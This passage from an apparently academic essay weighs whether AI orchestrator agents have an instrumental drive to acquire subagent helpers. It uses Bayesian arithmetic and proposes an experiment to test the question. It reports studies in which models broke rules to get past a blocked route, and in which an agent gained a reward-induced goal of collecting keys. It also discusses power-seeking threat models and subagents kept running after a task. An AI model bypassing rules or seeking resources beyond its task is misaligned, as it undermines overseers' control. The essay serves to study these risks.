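Another objection is that, even if the reports are accurate, they may not show an orchestrator's default disposition, because they describe policies that training has already changed. In the one-choice model, training makes spawning less likely whenever delegation lowers the success rate, whatever originally caused the policy to spawn. Suppose an orchestrator began training with a preference for using helpers but gave them vague instructions. Its delegated attempts would score below average, so training would gradually remove both the preference and the vague instructions. The final policy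 would look exactly like one that never had the preference.

This objection supports only a weak version of the drive. Omohundro described tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them, and rewarding correct answers is not an attempt to counteract them. If ordinary training on results can remove a drive by accident, that drive is easier to remove than the one he described. But his claim was about sufficiently advanced systems, and an orchestrator that can't yet write a clear instruction to a subagent may not be advanced enough.

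### Helpers the orchestrator hardly knew

The third premise, that the orchestrators had subagents they knew to be useful, is the weakest. The developers made subagents available, but whether subagents are useful depends on the task. Yuan and colleagues represent an attempt at a task as a graph whose edges show how its parts depend on one another. They recommend delegating work only at bridge edges, whose removal splits the graph into independent components. They also found that adding agents, or allowing more levels of delegation, did not reliably help. An orchestrator that works alone on a tightly coupled task has made a good choice, and that choice is not evidence for or against a drive to acquire helpers.

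Delegating can go wrong even when a task divides well. Mowshowitz quotes Sergey Alexashenko, who asked K2.5's swarm to compile a spreadsheet. As far as he could tell, it got about 800 cells right, but it had divided the work by rows, so each subagent defined the columns slightly differently. This made further edits nearly impossible. An orchestrator can avoid this by defining each column before it delegates, but it has to learn to do so.

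The remaining question is what an orchestrator knows about its helpers. Zheng and colleagues explain that language models have not seen parallel thinking until developers teach it to them, because people may think along several lines at once but write down only a summary. Delegation, however, is common in human writing, which is full of managers, employees, assistants and contractors, so a language model has certainly read that extra people speed up a large job. This is the best defense of the premise, since it suggests that an orchestrator could see the value of subagents without having launched one.

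But general knowledge of this kind doesn't tell an orchestrator whether these particular subagents, working from its instructions, will produce a better table than it would alone. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) describes a frontier model that did not match its delegation to its helper's value, which was real but varied by task. The model could move a robot with its own commands or hand control to a policy trained for robot tasks. Having the policy available helped most on tasks where the policy was better than the model, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.68 for the two policies tested. The amount the model delegated did not follow the policy's competence in this way. The model also divided each job into subgoals, but these didn't reach the policy, which always pursued the whole task.

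The premises also have to be true of the same system. Zheng and colleagues measured a decline in paths that weren't clearly useful. K2.5's subagents helped the trained orchestrator, but they may not have helped one that hadn't yet learned to direct them. Su and colleagues measured a decline and had evidence of usefulness, but for visual tools rather than subagents. No published case includes a measured decline in spawning when the subagents were clearly useful and familiar to the orchestrator.

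### The weight of the observation

Doubts about the premises don't make the observation worthless. They reduce its weight, and a calculation with invented numbers can show by how much.

Suppose that unfamiliarity alone causes collapse with probability u, whether or not the orchestrator has the drive. Where unfamiliarity does not cause it, collapse still happens with probability 0.1 if the orchestrator has the drive and 0.6 if it doesn't. Then

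P(collapse, given the drive) = u + (1 − u) × 0.1

P(collapse, given no drive) = u + (1 − u) × 0.6

The ratio of the two shows how strongly a collapse favours "no drive". The last column of the table gives the updated probability that there is no drive, starting from 50% before the collapse is taken into account.

| u | Collapse, given the drive | Collapse, given no drive | Ratio in favour of no drive | Probability of no drive afterwards |
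|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1.1 to 1 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1.5 to 1 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 to 1 | 86% |

The observation shifts our fifty-fifty reader's estimate by only three percentage points if unfamiliarity usually causes collapse, but it is moderately strong evidence against the drive if unfamiliarity rarely does. Most of the disagreement about serial collapse should therefore be about u. A high u seems right for an orchestrator that spawns subagents in one attempt out of a hundred and gives them vague instructions, and a low u for one that has delegated to subagents thousands of times and can predict what they return.

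Five collapses can be weaker evidence against the drive than one. Developers train orchestrators in similar ways, so unfamiliarity probably affects all of them or none. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that it makes all five collapse. The probability of five collapses is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1⁵ with the drive, or just over 0.800, and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6⁵ without it, or about 0.816. The ratio is only 1.02 to 1, because a long run of failures is so improbable without a common cause that it is mainly evidence of one. If the five collapses had unrelated causes, we could multiply their individual ratios, and with u at 0.8 the result would be about 1.8 to 1.

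Given the same numbers, the collapse can't be ignored altogether. When u is 0.8, an orchestrator avoids collapse with probability 0.18 if it has the drive and 0.08 if it doesn't. Unprompted spawning would therefore favour the drive by 2.25 to 1, and this ratio is the same for every value of u below 1. Anyone who would count unprompted spawning as evidence for the drive has to count collapse as evidence against it, though they can reasonably treat it as weaker evidence, because collapse was likely either way.

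### Versions of the drive that collapse tells against

The calculation assumes that unfamiliarity is equally likely to make an agent collapse whether or not it has the drive. That is reasonable if the agent seeks helpers only when it knows their value, but not if the drive is so strong that it appears without practice. An orchestrator with such a strong drive would keep trying its subagents even while it was still using them badly, so unfamiliarity would not make it collapse. Its probability of collapse would be 0.1, compared with 0.92 for an orchestrator without any drive, so a single collapse would favour "no drive" over the strong drive by about 9 to 1.

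Collapse is also evidence against the idea that these models want helpers for their own sake. In the running example of clumsy delegation, a policy that stops delegating hasn't shown that it values helpers enough to give up 20 points of success. This is weaker evidence than the same choice by a person would be, because training may have removed the desire without the model ever weighing it against anything. But if models acquired strong desires for helpers just from learning to complete tasks, we would expect some developer to report an orchestrator that kept launching subagents despite poor results and no reward for launching them. Developers who rewarded only results mostly complain that their orchestrators launch too few subagents.

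Under-spawning is evidence against the view that all goal-directed AI systems, even fairly weak ones, are driven to acquire things. Bostrom doesn't hold that view.

The finding has little bearing on agents that have learned what helpers do, the kind Bostrom's prediction is about. Some of the models, such as ParaManager, were small and could not plan how to use a workforce. An agent that has directed thousands of subagents, and has a record of which jobs they did well, might seek them eagerly. The early failures of its predecessors would give us almost no reason to expect otherwise.

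If we use this defence to dismiss every agent that neglects its helpers as not yet capable enough, no observation could count as evidence against the drive. Anyone who uses it therefore has to state in advance what an agent must know before its neglect of helpers counts as evidence. Today's coding agents may already know enough. Codex delegated in every run where Lyu and colleagues allowed it to, so if it stopped, unfamiliarity would no longer be a good explanation.

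Even if the drive exists, the argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe requires a much stronger claim than Goal Pursuit. Thorstad's paper calls this claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. An orchestrator that always launched the best number of subagents would support Goal Pursuit for one modest kind of resource, but this would not show that it would take helpers at other people's expense.

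An orchestrator that doesn't use its allowance might still pursue resources dangerously under other conditions, for instance when its usual way of working is blocked. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found the most rule-breaking under that condition, which training on museum tables doesn't normally create.

### Spawning after a reward for it

The converse inference would be that an orchestrator has a drive to acquire helpers if it keeps spawning subagents after the developer stops rewarding it for doing so. On this view, the reward only introduced the orchestrator to helpers, and it now seeks them of its own accord. If a collapse isn't evidence against the drive when the orchestrator is unfamiliar with helpers, then spawning by one that is familiar with them would seem to be informative.

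Spawning that continues after the bonus ends is evidence about whether subagents are useful. But it can continue without a drive to acquire helpers, either because delegation has become the better choice or because training ends before the habit fades. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an orchestrator without the drive has useful subagents in 60 percent of cases and keeps spawning in all of them. In half of the remaining cases, training ends before the habit fades. The orchestrator then keeps spawning with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If an orchestrator with the drive keeps spawning with probability 0.95, continued spawning favours the drive by only about 1.2 to 1.

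A reward can also create the desire that an observer then takes for a default. Thorstad describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys also developed the goal of collecting keys. In places with many keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. An orchestrator that earned a bonus for every subagent might similarly come to value subagents for their own sake. Thorstad doubts that such confusion is likely in systems trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge, and notes that language models can easily explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. But a model that can explain a mistake may still make it, and a bonus that shapes thousands of attempts may affect what a model does more than what it says.

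The published runs fit this cautious reading. Zheng and colleagues' model branched less after its bonus ended, which is weak evidence against a lasting desire. K2.5 kept working in parallel, but a limit on critical steps made working alone impractical.

Spawning that grows without any reward for it, as in Pan and colleagues' number puzzles, is better evidence of a drive to acquire helpers than spawning that continues after a bonus for it ends. But that model had many worked examples and little room to work alone, so an outcome reward was enough to explain the growth.

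Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give a similar warning about their own results. A model that takes a useful shortcut may have misunderstood its instructions or may be repeating an association from its training, so the behaviour alone does not confirm that agents seek such means because they judge them useful. Their best safeguard is to compare a permitted shortcut that helps with a permitted one that doesn't, which varies usefulness while holding permission constant.

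### An experiment that would tell the explanations apart

A test of the drive should use the same kind of comparison with subagents. It has to give the orchestrator equal experience of working alone and delegating, vary how useful the subagents are and how many resources they use, and offer no extra reward for using them. It should then count how many subagents the orchestrator spawns beyond the useful number and how many it keeps after the task.

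The experiment would begin with practice, in which the software randomly decides how many subagents, if any, the orchestrator gets for each attempt. The orchestrator learns from the results, but the training algorithm leaves the imposed decision out of the update. The orchestrator can therefore learn to write better instructions without direct pressure to spawn more or less. Its spawn rate might still drift because all its behaviours share the same weights, so the developer should measure it before and after practice.

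Next, the developer finds the useful number by imposing different numbers of subagents on tasks that the orchestrator hasn't seen. The scores for the museum table might look like this, with a charge of 1 or 3 points for each subagent:

| Subagents | Score | Score after a charge of 1 each | Score after a charge of 3 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 60 | 58 | 54 |
| 4 | 68 | 64 | 56 |
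| 6 | 72 | 66 | 54 |
| 8 | 73 | 65 | 49 |
| 12 | 73 | 61 | 37 |

Of the numbers tested, six subagents is best at the lower charge and four at the higher one. An orchestrator that launches nine at the lower charge has launched three too many. The developer should repeat this for tasks with different structures, using the bridge edges of Yuan and colleagues to choose some that split into independent parts and some that don't. When each step of a task depends on the one before, the useful number of subagents may be zero.

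The orchestrator chooses for itself only at this stage. The prompt mentions the subagents and states the charge, but neither recommends nor discourages delegation. Training has to stop by then, because further training on the score with the charge included would push any policy toward the number of subagents that maximizes that score, whatever the policy's dispositions.

When a task ends, the software closes all subagents unless the orchestrator takes a separate action to keep one running, so forgetting to close a subagent doesn't count as trying to keep it. In half of the attempts, the prompt says a similar table will follow, and in the other half it says this is the last job.

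| Condition | The orchestrator wants helpers for their own sake | It seeks helpers as a means | It has no tendency to seek helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful subagents, charge of 1 | Launches more than six | Launches about six | Launches few or none |
| Useful subagents, charge of 3 | Launches more than four | Launches about four | Launches few or none |
| Useless subagents | Launches some anyway | Launches none | Launches none |
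| The last job has ended | Keeps some running | Lets them close | Lets them close |
| Another job will follow | Keeps some running | Keeps them if that costs less than starting again | Lets them close |

An excess could also come from bad judgement. To check for this, the developer can offer something else on the same terms, such as extra web searches, and find the useful number of those in the same way. If the orchestrator uses too many searches as well as too many subagents, it may be poor at judging when extra resources are worth using, or it may have a general drive to acquire resources. An excess of subagents alone would point to something specific about helpers. A habit left over from earlier training could also produce that excess, so the model should come from a developer who never rewarded spawning and can show it. Commercial models don't meet this condition because their training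 isn't public.

A second copy of the orchestrator would skip the practice and receive the true table of scores in its prompt. If it launched about the right number of subagents, it would have acted on knowledge of their value without learning it by trial and error. If it worked alone while the practised copy delegated well, reading about the benefit would not have been enough to make it delegate. The result would help settle what "known to be useful" has to mean in the first premise.

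The developer would need only about 70 attempts in each condition to distinguish, at two standard errors, an orchestrator that keeps a subagent 5 percent of the time from one that does so 15 percent of the time, though a reliable result would take more. The practice stage would also bring u close to zero. If the practised orchestrator still ignored subagents that would have raised its score from 50 to 66 after the charge, the result would favour "no drive" by nearly 6 to 1 on the earlier numbers, instead of 1.1 to 1.

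The most demanding version of the test would run in a closed environment and allow fewer subagents than would be useful. A rule would forbid exceeding the limit, but the model would be able to break it. The rule's wording would have to stay the same throughout, because instructions can affect how often models break rules. When Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues repeated the blocked-route condition with the two Gemini models on three jobs, the models broke the rules in 13 of 18 attempts. A general reminder to report obstacles instead of bypassing them reduced this to 4.
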